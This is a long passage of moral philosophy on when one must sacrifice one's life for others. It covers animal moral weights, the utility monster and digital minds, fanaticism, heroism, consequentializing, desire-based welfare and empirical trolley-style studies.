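If only the interests of existing people count, you lose 40 units and nobody gains anything. Jan Narveson's slogan for this view was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". But a strict version would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. It would also give you no reason to sacrifice your life to stop a buried poison from leaking out in two hundred years.

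A milder version also counts people who will exist whatever you choose. The poison's victims may not be among them, because over two centuries, whether you live or die will probably affect who meets whom, and so who is born. Some defenders add that we have reason to prevent lives that would be bad overall, though we have no reason to create good ones.

Most people admire somebody who dies to save three strangers. I suspect they would be puzzled by somebody who died so that three more people could be born, unless there would otherwise be no future people. This is some reason to treat existing people differently from people who don't yet exist, but not to ignore them.

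### Other animals

Utilitarians usually count the welfare of every sentient being, so you might have to die to save animals. If you would lose 40 years and each animal you save would gain five, saving more than eight animals outweighs your loss when an animal's year counts as much as yours. It takes more than 80 animals if their years count a tenth as much, and more than 800 if they count a hundredth as much.

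To estimate such weights, researchers ask how much welfare an animal can have. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published estimates for 11 farmed species in January 2023. It assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts count equally whoever has them. It defined an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states the animal can be in, relative to the same difference for a human.

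Nobody can measure an animal's pleasure directly, so the researchers searched the scientific literature for traits that might go with more intense feelings, such as complicated decision-making or a rich emotional life. They combined the results in several models and adjusted them for the chance that the species isn't sentient. The median estimate was 0.515 of a human's range for a pig and 0.332 for a chicken. These numbers are very uncertain, with estimates for a pig running from 0.005 to 1.031, and the organisation calls them placeholders.

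Other researchers weight an animal's welfare by the number of neurons in its brain. Dusel and Wieck compare the weights that different methods give chickens, which differ by a factor of about 100,000. The table shows how many chickens you would have to save if each gained five years that were as good for a chicken as your years are for you.

| How the weight is set | A chicken's year, if a human's is 1 | Chickens needed to outweigh your 40 years |
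|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | More than 8 |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.332 | More than 24 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 0.0035 | More than 2,285 |
| All neurons, in proportion to their number | 0.0017 | About 4,600 |
| All neurons, in proportion to the square of their number | 0.000003 | About 2.6 million |

The last two rows use the same neuron count and differ only in the formula. We have little evidence about which formula is right, or whether neurons are the right thing to count, since many may have nothing to do with feeling.

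Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to estimate moral weights, but thinks people trust its numbers too much. The model that contributed most to those numbers records only whether a species has a trait, so shrimps and bonobos might both count as social, although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Little-studied species also get low scores because many of their traits are unknown.

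Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, agreed with these criticisms. He called the models "toy models" and said he had never taken the precise figures very seriously. But he added that correcting the mistakes would raise some estimates and lower others, and that we should have low confidence in the alternatives too. He argues that if only pleasure and pain matter, humans and other animals are probably not very different, so anyone who claims a large difference needs evidence. The page for the project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, says there is no accepted method for comparing welfare between species and describes the results as tentative.

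In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo observed that raising the number of neurons to the power of 0.188 roughly reproduces the book's estimates, giving about 0.30 for a chicken. Grilo considers any power from 0 to 2 reasonable. A power of 0 makes all species equal, and a power of 2 gives the last row of the table.

Doubting the higher estimates doesn't justify ignoring them. If you think a chicken's weight is equally likely to be 0.332 or 0.000003, the average is about 0.166, and more than 48 chickens outweigh you. But this calculation takes a human year as the fixed unit. If you fix a chicken year as the unit, a human year is worth either 3 or about 330,000 chicken years. The average is then about 164,000, and it would take about 1.3 million chickens to outweigh you. It isn't obvious which unit to hold fixed.

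The animals that people could most often rescue are farm animals, which have little time left to live. Suppose a barn containing a hundred pigs is on fire, and each pig would otherwise live another three months before slaughter. Leaving aside the pain of the fire, and using the estimate of 0.515, the pigs would together lose the equivalent of about 13 human years. On the impartial view, dying for them would be wrong, but if you were sure to save them all, you would have to accept a risk of death of up to 32 per cent. Few people would run into the barn at that risk. Some economists assume that pigs' lives on farms are so bad that the pigs would be better off not living them. If so, rescuing them benefits them only by sparing them the fire.

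Many people think that persons have a higher moral status than other animals, so that a person's welfare counts for more than an equal amount of an animal's. Kagan defends a view of this kind. In an example of his that Dusel and Wieck describe, a mouse and a human are drowning and have the same at stake. He thinks it would be very strange to toss a coin over which to save. If he is right, it takes more mice to outweigh you than comparing pleasures alone would suggest.

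Rethink Priorities considers this position very hard to defend. It is difficult to imagine a mouse with as much to lose as a human, so when we try, we may be judging ordinary mice instead. Ordinary mice do lose less by dying, arguably even per year of life lost, because they have no plans for death to cut short. We can count this as a smaller loss without giving the mouse a lower status. If we already give a mouse's life less weight because mice have simpler minds, lowering the mouse's status for the same reason would count the difference twice.

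There is also a historical reason to be wary of unequal weights. Mill had wanted everyone to count equally, but the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wanted to make utilitarianism mathematical, weighted each being's pleasure by its capacity for pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) argues that comparing species made unequal weights look objective, and that Edgeworth then used the same reasoning to justify them for different groups of humans. A defender of higher status can reply that everyone who can make plans and understand their life as a whole has the same status, however clever they are. Newborn babies can't do either, so their status needs a separate explanation.

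### The utility monster

If a human life outweighs the lives of hundreds of chickens because humans are capable of more welfare, then the life of a being capable of much more welfare than us could outweigh many human lives. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, a "utility monster" that gains far more from people's sacrifices than they lose. He objected that utilitarians would apparently have to let it eat us all.

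Suppose the monster gains 4,000 units from eating a person, and you have 40 years left, worth one unit each. The total rises by 3,960 if it eats you, so on the impartial view you must let it. Refusing to add up different people's losses doesn't protect you, because the monster alone would lose 100 times as much as you. If you may give your own welfare ten times its normal weight, you must still agree, but at 240 times you may refuse.

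The priority view protects some people from the monster. Suppose everyone has lived 40 years and has 40 left, and the monster starts with nothing. If the value of a life is the square root of its welfare, each person's death is a loss of about 2.62. Eating the first person gives the monster a gain of about 63, but each further person adds less. After 146 people, eating another would add less than 2.62, so the 147th person may live. If only suffering counts, nobody has to die to give the monster pleasure, though somebody might have to die if hunger were agony for it.

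A utilitarian can answer that we cannot really imagine a utility monster, so our horror at it tells us little. Parfit agreed that it is hard to picture a life millions of times better than the best human life. But he thought that a very large number of ordinary lives would raise the same problem for utilitarianism, and we can easily imagine a very large population. Someone who wants to reject the monster's claim but still give chickens a low weight has a harder task. They could say that persons have the highest possible status, so nothing could count for more. But neuron counts give chickens a low weight because they are used to estimate capacity for welfare, and the monster has more of that capacity than we do.

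Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds (conscious software) could turn the thought experiment into a practical problem. Such minds might think thousands of times faster than we do, need few resources and feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. A simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and let humanity die out once we were of no further use to them. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of all resources. The digital minds would lose almost nothing, and in a much richer world people could still be very well off. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that such estimates assume we can at least roughly compare human and digital welfare, and that it is not obvious we may add up the welfare of different individuals at all. Shulman and Bostrom also give the ease of copying software as a reason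 why digital minds could outweigh us. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this treats two different claims as one. A single mind that gains far more than you lose would be a utility monster, whereas a million copies that each stand to lose as much as you do would be like the strangers in the rescue case, but far more numerous.

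## Values other than welfare, and whether acting on them is a sacrifice

People who disagree about pigs, chickens and digital minds may all want to maximise welfare. The rule of maximising applies equally well to other values, and under some of them your 40 years don't count at all.

### Killings, forests, paintings and causes

Suppose you want there to be as few killings as possible. If two strangers are drowning by accident, this gives you no reason to die for them, since nobody is killing them. But suppose a gunman is waiting on the far bank for one stranger, and you can warn her only by swimming out through rough water, where you will drown. Your aim then requires you to do it, because that prevents a killing, even if you are 20 and she is 95. If you could save her only by stepping in front of the gun, there would be one killing either way, so you may do as you like.

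If you value only wild land, maximising that value requires you to die to save any patch of it, however small, and might require you to die even when nothing threatens it. Suppose feeding each person takes half a hectare of farmland, which would return to the wild if there were fewer people. The deaths of the two strangers would free one hectare and yours would free another half, so maximising wild land requires you to let them drown and then drown yourself. You would be excused only if you could protect more than half a hectare by staying alive, as a good campaigner might.

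If you value only great art, you must run into a burning museum to save a single masterpiece, even if you will die there, provided you can throw it out of a window first. A painter who would otherwise go on to produce two masterpieces must stay outside. If paintings are valuable only when somebody looks at them, you also have to count the viewers, including yourself.

The effect of a sacrifice on a political ideal is harder to calculate, because one death rarely decides anything. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Chris Heathwood, 2011) quotes D. W. Haslett's example of a man who sets himself on fire to protest against nuclear weapons. If all that matters is getting rid of the weapons, the man must do this whenever his death would help more than anything he could do by living. His life doesn't count for its own sake, so if he could do nothing to help the cause by living, he must kill himself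 even for a one in a billion chance of success.

Few people hold any of these values alone. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth, who could destroy all the remaining plants before dying. Many people feel that this would be wrong, even though nobody would be left to miss the plants. But they usually value nature in addition to welfare, which limits what you could be required to do for nature.

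Suppose that a masterpiece is worth as much as ten years of somebody's life. You would lose 40 years in the museum fire, so dying for three paintings would be wrong, dying for four would be optional, and dying for five would be required. In the rescue case with one stranger, the totals are equal, so you may refuse to save him. But if he is holding a masterpiece that would sink with him, the total is 50 if you die and 40 if you don't, so you must die.

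One way to guarantee that no number of paintings could outweigh a life is to put welfare first and let art count only as a tie-breaker. But then a museum guard with 40 years left would be wrong to accept a one in a million risk of death to save every painting in Florence, if we ignore the pleasure people get from looking at them. On this view, even his expected loss of 21 minutes of life outweighs all the paintings.

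Another way is to let each further painting add less value. If the first is worth ten years and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, all the paintings in the world are worth less than 20 years, so you never have to die for them. But then losing a thousand masterpieces is less than twice as bad as losing one. I find this easier to accept than the guard's verdict, but neither fits very well with how people care about art.

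### The fanatic who accepts his own death

The maximising rule doesn't require anyone to hold more than one value, or a decent one. Someone could hold a single horrible value and follow it consistently to their own death. R. M. Hare, who developed the two-level view, spent much of his career asking what, if anything, such a person has got wrong.

Hare thought that a moral judgement is a prescription, something like a command, and that anyone who makes one must apply it to every similar case, including those in which the roles are reversed. In his main example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B may want to imprison A. But if he claims that he *ought* to, he has to agree that C ought to imprison him, which he is unlikely to do.

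The argument works on B because he cares more about his own freedom than about the principle. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare conceded that it fails against a "fanatic", somebody who will sacrifice his own interests to an ideal. A consistent Nazi who learned that he and his family were Jewish would have to accept that they should all go to the death camps. If he really accepts this, he has applied his judgement to every similar case, as Hare required.

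According to Carvalho de Oliveira's *Fanático moral* (2021), Hare's early reply was that most apparent fanatics have reasoned badly, believe falsehoods about their victims or can't imagine being in their place, and would give up their ideal if they corrected these mistakes. He expected very few fanatics to remain, and thought they became dangerous mainly by misleading other people, who could protect themselves by learning how moral reasoning works. In *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, David Norton objected that Hare was using "fortunate contingent facts" where he needed a moral argument. The objection seems fair, since the number of fanatics doesn't affect whether fanaticism is wrong.

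Hare tried to do better in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that you can't fully know what it is like to be in someone's place, with that person's wishes, unless you now want those wishes satisfied, just as strongly, if you were in that place. A Nazi who really understood what it would be like to be his victim would therefore come to wish, as strongly as the victim does, not to be murdered in that position. On this view, the Nazi's ideal is only one more preference, and he must weigh it against the preferences of everyone he would kill. This led Hare to a form of utilitarianism on which we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible.

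Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), replies that what you *would* want in some situation is different from what you *do* want for that situation. He imagines becoming a racist who wants his racist wishes satisfied. Chappell can easily imagine having those wishes, but he still opposes them, and hopes that he would instead meet a greater variety of people and change his mind. The Nazi can likewise think that his Jewish counterpart's opposition to Nazism ought to be ignored.

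Chappell notes that Hare knew of this distinction but thought that fully grasping what you would want makes you want it now. That is plausible for pain. If somebody imagines being tortured and feels no aversion to it, we may doubt that he has really imagined it. But it doesn't follow that the aversion must outweigh his ideal.

Even if Hare is right, the fanatics' preferences could outweigh their victims' if the fanatics wanted their ideal strongly enough or were numerous enough. If a victim's wish to live is a hundred times as strong as each fanatic's wish for the victim's death, more than a hundred fanatics per victim would be enough. Carvalho de Oliveira explains that Hare accepted that the fanatics' preference should then be acted on, but thought it very unlikely that people would ever have such preferences.

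So consistency alone does not seem to rule a value out. This is awkward for anyone who, like Smart, thinks ultimate principles express attitudes, because the Nazi's attitudes are consistent with one another. To reject his value, we have to object to the value itself, for instance because it gives no weight to the people who would be killed for it. The same objection applies to someone who would let strangers drown to save a hectare of wild land. Being ready to die for an ideal shows that a person is sincere, but we may be tempted to take it as evidence for the ideal too.

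### Whether a hero is too valuable to lose

Most of us admire people who would die for others, and we might want there to be more of them. Saul Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, argues that if such people's moral worth adds value to the world, it is probably a mistake for one of them to die for one ordinary person.

He assumes that the rescuer has a good life ahead and no young children who depend on her, and that nobody has a duty to make the sacrifice. He begins with rescues that most of us would think mistaken, such as running into a burning house for a hamster, or three good people dying to save a hate-filled bully who is no longer dangerous. Saving the bully seems no better if only one good person dies, so the worth of the person saved apparently matters.

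But the worth of the person who dies should count too. By giving her life, the rescuer becomes a hero, which very few people are. The world loses a hero and keeps an ordinary person, so she has made the same kind of mistake as the people who died for the bully. Smilansky uses no figures, but suppose that an ordinary person is worth 40 units and heroism adds 20. The world then loses 60 units to save 40, and the more we admire what she did, the greater the net loss.

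Self-sacrifice makes more sense for people who have done wrong. Smilansky's example is a repentant Mafia killer who tells the police everything, knowing that his former associates will probably murder him for it. He has much less moral worth than an ordinary person, and he regains some by taking the risk.

One reply to the puzzle is that a heroic act adds value to the world, not only to the hero. Smilansky answers that this assumes the act was good, which is what he is questioning. He grants that a death in a failed rescue is better in one way than a senseless death on the road, but he doesn't think this makes up for losing the hero. Others say that heroes inspire the rest of us. Smilansky expects this effect to be small, and finds it repellent that a slight rise in charitable giving might justify somebody's death.

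Smilansky also doesn't think we can solve the puzzle by giving everyone equal worth whatever they do, because then dying for the bully wouldn't be a mistake. A more promising idea is that anybody above a basic level of decency is worth dying for, which would explain why the hamster and the bully are not. Smilansky says this doesn't address the loss of an exceptional person. But a defender of the idea denies that the rescuer's extra worth should count against her choice, so Smilansky needs to argue that it should, rather than point to the loss again.

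I think the argument has a deeper problem. Smilansky assumes that most of a hero's extra worth comes from the act itself. If you stay on the bank, you remain an ordinary person and the stranger drowns, which leaves 40 units. If you go, you die and the stranger survives, which also leaves 40. Neither choice leaves a living hero, so going doesn't deprive the world of one it could have kept. To show that going is worse, Smilansky would have to say that it is better never to have had a hero than to have had one and lost her, and few of us think this about people we admire who died young.

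Smilansky means his argument to cover rescues that are dangerous but not certain to kill you, so you might survive as a living hero. Suppose the stranger will certainly survive if you try. By his way of counting, your expected loss from trying is 60 units times your risk of death, while you lose 40 by refusing, so trying is better whenever the risk is below two thirds. If heroes are worth more, the limit is lower, and an extra worth of 360 units would bring it to 10 per cent. But this calculation leaves out that the world gains a hero if you survive, which is another reason to try.

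Smilansky supports his view with a thought experiment. You learn that someone swam out to save a stranger and that one of them drowned, but you don't know which. He expects you to hope that the hero survived. Perhaps you would, but he admits that this hope doesn't settle what anyone may do. We can hope that a poor person wins the lottery instead of a billionaire without being allowed to fix the draw. The hero has also already acted by the time you are hoping, and the survival of either swimmer would mean something different from the survival of a person who stayed on the bank.

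My objection doesn't help with another result, which Smilansky admits sounds absurd at first. The more heroic people have been, the more carefully they should apparently look after themselves. Smilansky thinks a woman who once risked her life to save a drowning child is still a hero many years later. If she now dies saving a stranger from drowning, the world loses her 60 units and keeps the stranger's 40, and this time it could have kept the 60, so she should apparently let the stranger drown.

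We could deny that her worth lasts, but he thinks this would be as unfair as forgetting a war hero once peace comes. A better answer uses Pettit's distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. It may be that we should show and admire courage without also having to preserve a supply of it. If the woman stays on the bank to preserve her own moral worth, she treats it like a painting to be saved from a fire, and it is doubtful that she still has as much of it. Someone who thinks every value should be promoted can't give this answer, and will have to accept that old heroes should leave rescues to other people.

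### Restating any moral view as maximising

If we can include a hero's worth in the ranking of outcomes, we can include other things too. Some philosophers think we can restate almost any moral view as a form of consequentialism by changing what counts as good and bad until the best outcome always comes from an act the view permits. They call this consequentializing.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, credits Jamie Dreier with the standard way of consequentializing a moral rule. A consequentialist seems bound to reject the ban on pushing the man off the footbridge to save the five, because fewer people die if you push him. But we can count the act as part of its own outcome and say that a killing is so bad in itself that one death and a killing are worse than five deaths. Pushing the man then has the worse outcome, so a consequentialist can agree that it is wrong.

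As Robert Nozick pointed out, this isn't enough if the ban on killing holds even when killing would prevent more killings. If a villain started the trolley, the five deaths would also be killings, so someone who wants as few killings as possible must push the man. The usual remedy is an agent-relative ranking, in which a person's own killings count as worse, for that person, than killings by others.

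Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, uses an example from Mark Schroeder to show why one ordinary ranking won't do. Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing somebody, but only by killing somebody himself. Write H for the outcome in which only Hans kills, HF for the one in which Hans and Franz both kill, and so on. If Hans must not kill, then FJ has to rank above H. If Jens must not kill, HF has to rank above J. But fewer killings are better than more, so H ranks above HF, and J above FJ. Putting these together gives

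FJ > H > HF > J > FJ

and FJ would have to be better than itself. The contradiction disappears if Hans and Jens have separate rankings.

Sometimes even a ranking that depends on the person is too simple. Suppose you started the trolley yourself and now regret it. If you push the man, you will have killed one person instead of five. If pushing him is still wrong, your ranking has to depend on the time as well as on the person, so that killing one person now counts as worse than the five killings you have already set in motion.

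We can include your own death in a personal ranking too, for instance by counting it as ten times as bad as a stranger's. But then dying for two strangers would be wrong, which is the problem Kagan raised for Nagel. Most people think this sacrifice is optional. A permission like this is harder to restate as maximising a value than a ban is, and needs something more complicated, such as Portmore's two rankings or outcomes that can't be compared.

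The instruction to maximise a value therefore does not determine when you should sacrifice your life. Godwin, who thought the valet should choose to die, and someone who would let ten strangers drown can both follow it. They disagree about what belongs in the ranking and whether everyone must share it. Restating their views in the same form is useful because it makes this disagreement easy to see.

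Critics object that ranking outcomes relative to each agent makes consequentialism trivial. Most people who find consequentialism attractive do so because it seems that you can't do wrong by bringing about the best outcome. Howard reports that, according to the critics, this thought has nothing to do with the outcome that is best relative to you. It is also unclear what "best relative to you" means. If it means best *for* you, the theory looks like egoism. If it means the outcome you have most reason to prefer, we need an account of those reasons. Often the only evidence that you should prefer five deaths to one killing is that the killing would be wrong, but a consequentialist is supposed to explain the wrongness by the outcome.

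Muñoz argues that the recipe goes wrong earlier, even when everybody has the same ranking. He thinks consequentialism is compelling only if acting is simply making the world go one way rather than another, because then it is hard to see what could make an act wrong except a bad result. But whether you killed the man on the footbridge or let him die depends on more than results, since he was in no danger until you arrived. People who think this difference matters in itself have given up the view of action that made consequentialism compelling.

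Consequentializers can reply that what an act brings about includes the act itself as well as its effects. Muñoz accepts this usage but argues that it gives us no reason to think that one of two acts with the same effects is worse. His argument seems right about people drawn to consequentialism by its simplicity. It matters less to someone who only wants a common form for comparing moral views.

Howard thinks that we can restate a ban on killing without giving everyone a separate scale of value. Suppose you are rich, and a shop has one free month of groceries left to give to either you or the woman in the next queue. She looks poorer, so you think it would be better if she got it. Then you realise that you are looking in a mirror. "She gets it" and "I get it" describe the same event, but you valued them differently. Howard proposes that, for everybody, the thought "I myself will kill" is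 worse than the thought "that man will kill". Only Hans can think of Hans's killing as his own, so no single ranking has to include both Hans's and Jens's first-person thoughts, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

You could extend the idea to your own death by saying that "I will die" is worse than "someone will die". But then Mill's impartial spectator could not rank the outcomes for you, since he can't have your first-person thought. Everyone would use the same scale and still reach verdicts as personal as before. Pettit reserves the name "consequentialism" for views with a value that everyone shares, which seems sensible to me because the word then still separates Godwin from his critics.

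### Getting what you most want

The protester, the fanatic and the hero are all doing what they most want to do. If your welfare consists in getting what you most want, it is hard to see how their acts make any of them worse off. In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Mark Overvold (1980) used this problem to attack a popular account of welfare, on which the best act for you is the one you would most want to do if you were fully informed.

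Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, sums up his three conditions for self-sacrifice:

1. You expect the act to cost you some welfare.
2. You do it voluntarily.
3. You could have done something else that, as you correctly believed, would have been better for you.

Overvold added that we probably reserve the word "self-sacrifice" for large losses, though his argument doesn't depend on this. If you act voluntarily and know what will happen, you do what you most want. On the account he was attacking, that is also what is best for you, so no act can meet all three conditions for self-sacrifice. He used "want" broadly enough to include a sense of duty and every other motive, so people who act from duty are not an exception.

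His example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He can't afford it, but he has a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and have happy lives. Clearly the father gave up a great deal for them, but on this account he did what was best for himself.

Overvold saw two solutions. One was to return to the view that welfare is only pleasure and the absence of pain, but he thought that knowledge and achievement also make people's lives go better. He preferred the other, which was to count only some desires towards welfare. A desire counts if you want something that could not happen unless you existed at the time, such as finishing a novel you are writing. The father's desire that his sons finish college doesn't count, because they could do so whether or not he was alive. He therefore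 gave up a long life and got nothing in return that counts towards his welfare.

A theory of welfare that counts only desires that can't be satisfied unless you exist leaves out too much. Heathwood points out that if you badly want your team to win tonight and it does, things have gone well for you in at least one respect, although the team could have won without you. The theory also counts some desires it shouldn't. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, notes that you can't do your duty unless you exist, so the desire to do it counts. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade because he most wants to do his duty would then not be sacrificing himself. Similarly, a rescuer's act could be a sacrifice if she wants the strangers to survive, but not if she wants to be the one who saves them.

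Barrett suggests that only what you want for your own sake counts towards your welfare. A father might want his daughter to win the same prize for her sake or for his own. On this view, the rescuer's wish doesn't add to her welfare if she has it for the strangers' sake. This may seem circular, if "for my own sake" just means "because it is good for me". Barrett replies that wanting something for somebody's sake is a basic feature of desire, like wanting it strongly, and that we can recognise it without first knowing what welfare is.

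Heathwood thinks no restriction is necessary. He separates two theories that are easy to confuse. According to Life Preferentism, the best life for you is the one you now prefer, and Overvold's objection succeeds against this theory. According to Desire Satisfactionism, the best life for you is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires across the whole life, weighted by their strength, so your present preference has no special authority. If the father had lived, he would have felt guilty for a while, got over it and had many years of getting what he wanted. On this theory, living would therefore have been better for him, even though he preferred to die.

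Heathwood argues that somebody who understood this could still prefer the worse life. People put off going to the dentist even when they know they will regret it. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In the first, she fully enjoys a life of pleasure while everyone else is miserable, and she no longer cares about them. In the second, she does hard work that she hates while everyone else flourishes. She knows that the first life would satisfy her desires better, but she chooses the second.

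In the rescue case with two strangers, suppose that your 40 units come from satisfying desires about your own life, and that you also want the strangers to survive, for their sake. If this desire is worth 10 units, then on these theories satisfying it adds 10 to your welfare and frustrating it takes 10 away.

| What your welfare consists in | Your welfare if you die / live, when the wish is worth 10 | When the wish is worth 30 |
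|---|---|---|
| The life you now prefer | Dying is best for you | Dying is best for you |
| All your desires over your life (Heathwood) | 10 / 30 | 30 / 10 |
| Only desires that involve you (Overvold), or that you have for your own sake (Barrett) | 0 / 40 | 0 / 40 |

On Heathwood's theory, your death is a sacrifice as long as the wish is worth less than 20 units, half the welfare you have left. If it is worth more, you would be worse off living with your refusal than dying. Heathwood accepts this kind of result. He says that if someone would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that giving is better for them, they make no real sacrifice by giving, though we may still praise their generosity.

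He applies the same reasoning to Alice, who wants to go dancing on Friday but chooses to help at a soup kitchen. How good the disco would have been for her depends on the desires she would have had there, such as wanting to hear the next song. If those desires would have been strong and satisfied, she made a sacrifice, even though staying at the soup kitchen all evening seems to show that she wanted to be there more. If she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he thinks it is no longer obvious that she made one.

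Mariqueo-Russell finds this explanation incomplete, because some sacrifices feel like acting against what you most want at the time. His example is spending a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution instead of lying in the park. He suggests that a weaker desire sometimes moves us more than a stronger one, and gives a reason to think that how strongly we want something can differ from how strongly we are motivated to do it. A severely depressed man longed to go to his son's wedding and had electroshock therapy to prepare for it, but on the day he couldn't get out of bed. If a desire to help people can, conversely, motivate us more than its strength would suggest, a rescuer may want to live more than she wants to save the strangers even as she jumps in.

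We can therefore still call nearly every rescuer's death a sacrifice. Only Life Preferentism rules this out in principle, and it is implausible anyway, because it implies that whatever life you now prefer is best for you, even if you will soon regret it. On Heathwood's theory, the death is not a sacrifice for people who could hardly bear to live after refusing. This might include the protester, if his hatred of nuclear weapons would have spoiled the rest of his life. I doubt that the theory is right about him, because he still gives up every year he had left, and does so for other people. Barrett's account seems to describe him better.

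The choice of welfare theory also affects whether you must die on the impartial view. With one stranger and no wish to save him, the totals are 40 and 40, so you may refuse. If you do wish him to live, and the wish is worth 10 units, Heathwood's theory gives a total of 50 if you die and 30 if you don't, so you must die. A kind person would then have a duty to die that a selfish person would not. A utilitarian who wants to avoid this has a reason not to count wishes for other people's sake toward a person's own welfare. Sider's Gallant, who skips a film he wants to see, would still be giving up something that counts toward his welfare.

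## What people judge and do when their own life is at stake

Critics of the impartial view say that nearly everyone thinks you may refuse to die for two strangers. Sider relied on the idea that we may harm ourselves more freely than we may harm others. Psychologists have tested some of these claims by asking people about imaginary cases, and a few have studied people who actually gave a kidney to a stranger or risked their lives for one.

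### Yourself or the workman

In 2011 Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser asked people taking an online questionnaire, the Moral Sense Test, to choose among the three options in Thomson's bystander case. Some read about a man called Jesse, and others read the same story about "you". Di Nucci reports that 38 per cent said Jesse should turn the trolley onto himself, and 34 per cent said they should turn it onto themselves.

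Huebner and Hauser found that fewer than one in five of their participants would have let the five die, and concluded that Thomson's view was at odds with common sense. Di Nucci replied that they had asked the wrong question, because Thomson's prediction was about the ordinary case, in which the bystander can only turn the trolley onto the workman or do nothing. She had predicted that people would change their minds about that case after thinking about one where the bystander could also sacrifice himself.

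To test this, Di Nucci surveyed 152 people online. Among 45 who began with the ordinary case, 67 per cent said they would turn the trolley onto the workman. Among 75 who began with Thomson's three options, 39 per cent then said they would do so in the ordinary case.

Another 32 people were first given three options that didn't include their own death, and 56 per cent of them then turned the trolley in the ordinary case. Di Nucci concluded that the option of self-sacrifice, not just any extra option, changed people's minds. But in groups this small, a gap like the one between 56 and 39 per cent would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so the evidence for his explanation is weak.

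His survey also makes Huebner and Hauser's figures look less stable. The table shows what people said the bystander should do when he had all three options.

| Who answered | Let the five die | Kill the workman | Die himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and Hauser, about "Jesse" | 19% | 43% | 38% |
| Huebner and Hauser, about "you" | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| Di Nucci, three options first | 50% | 35% | 15% |
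| Di Nucci, ordinary case first | 33% | 36% | 31% |

Between 15 and 38 per cent of people chose to die, depending on the survey and the order of the questions. It is also unclear whether people who said they "should" turn the trolley onto themselves meant that it was their duty, as the impartial view implies, or only that it would be the most admirable thing to do.

*Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez and colleagues, 2014) reports that most people see moral virtue in dying to save others but few endorse doing it. Its seven experiments asked about dying to save five members of one's own country, and looked at people who feel at one with their group, who are more willing to die for it. In an earlier study, Swann found that Spaniards approved more of dying for other Spaniards than for Americans, whereas an impartial person would treat both groups alike.

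### Jumping and pushing

If you are heavy enough to stop the trolley, you could jump off the footbridge instead of pushing someone else. In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (2015), Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues asked 122 students in India and the United States to rate their approval of each act from 1 to 6. Jumping scored 3.78 on average and pushing 3.31. The students' approval of turning a switch did not reliably depend on whether it killed the person who turned it (3.87) or somebody else (3.98).

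Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether people approve of jumping because the person who jumps gives up so much. They gave 364 Iranian and 58 American students a wider range of stories in which one death would save several people, this time using a scale from −3 to 3. Sacrificing yourself scored 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14 and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. People approved least of sacrificing a relative, even though losing a child or a parent is terrible. This fits the idea that you have the right to give up your own life but not a relative's.

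The last experiment is harder to fit with the idea that consent explains the preference for jumping. Sachdeva and colleagues showed 186 people online a drawing and a short description of someone jumping or pushing, either through that person's eyes or from the outside. People who saw it through the person's eyes preferred jumping, by 4.44 to 3.47 on the six-point scale, while people who saw it from outside showed no reliable preference. A man who jumps has consented to his death in both versions, so if consent explained the preference, it should have appeared in both. But with only about 46 people in each of the four groups, the researchers could easily have missed a real preference among those who saw it from outside.

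These ratings show that people mildly approve of self-sacrifice, but not whether they think it is required, because nobody was asked whether it would be wrong to stay on the bridge. Someone who thinks jumping is heroic but optional could give it the same score as someone who thinks it is a duty.

### Behind the wheel

People answering a questionnaire have plenty of time and no reason to be afraid. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car instead. They wore a headset, drove through fog and had four seconds to choose between two lanes. When one lane held one person and the other held two, only 7 of the 189 drivers hit the two.

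In another set of trials, one lane held between two and seven people and the other ran off a cliff. Most drivers behaved as if they had a threshold, hitting smaller groups and driving off the cliff to avoid larger ones. The model that best fitted the sample as a whole had drivers switch to the cliff between four and five people. Faulhaber and colleagues also report that about half the drivers were consistently willing to die for a single person, but the smallest group they list for these trials was two, so the figure probably describes drivers who chose the cliff every time.

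On the impartial view, every driver should have chosen to go off the cliff, even to save only two people. About half of the drivers seem to have agreed, and the rest gave their own lives extra weight, as Scheffler would permit. Somebody who would hit four people but die to save five values their own life at between four and five times another person's. So the title's claim about utilitarianism describes the drivers well when they were choosing between other people, but less well when they might die themselves.

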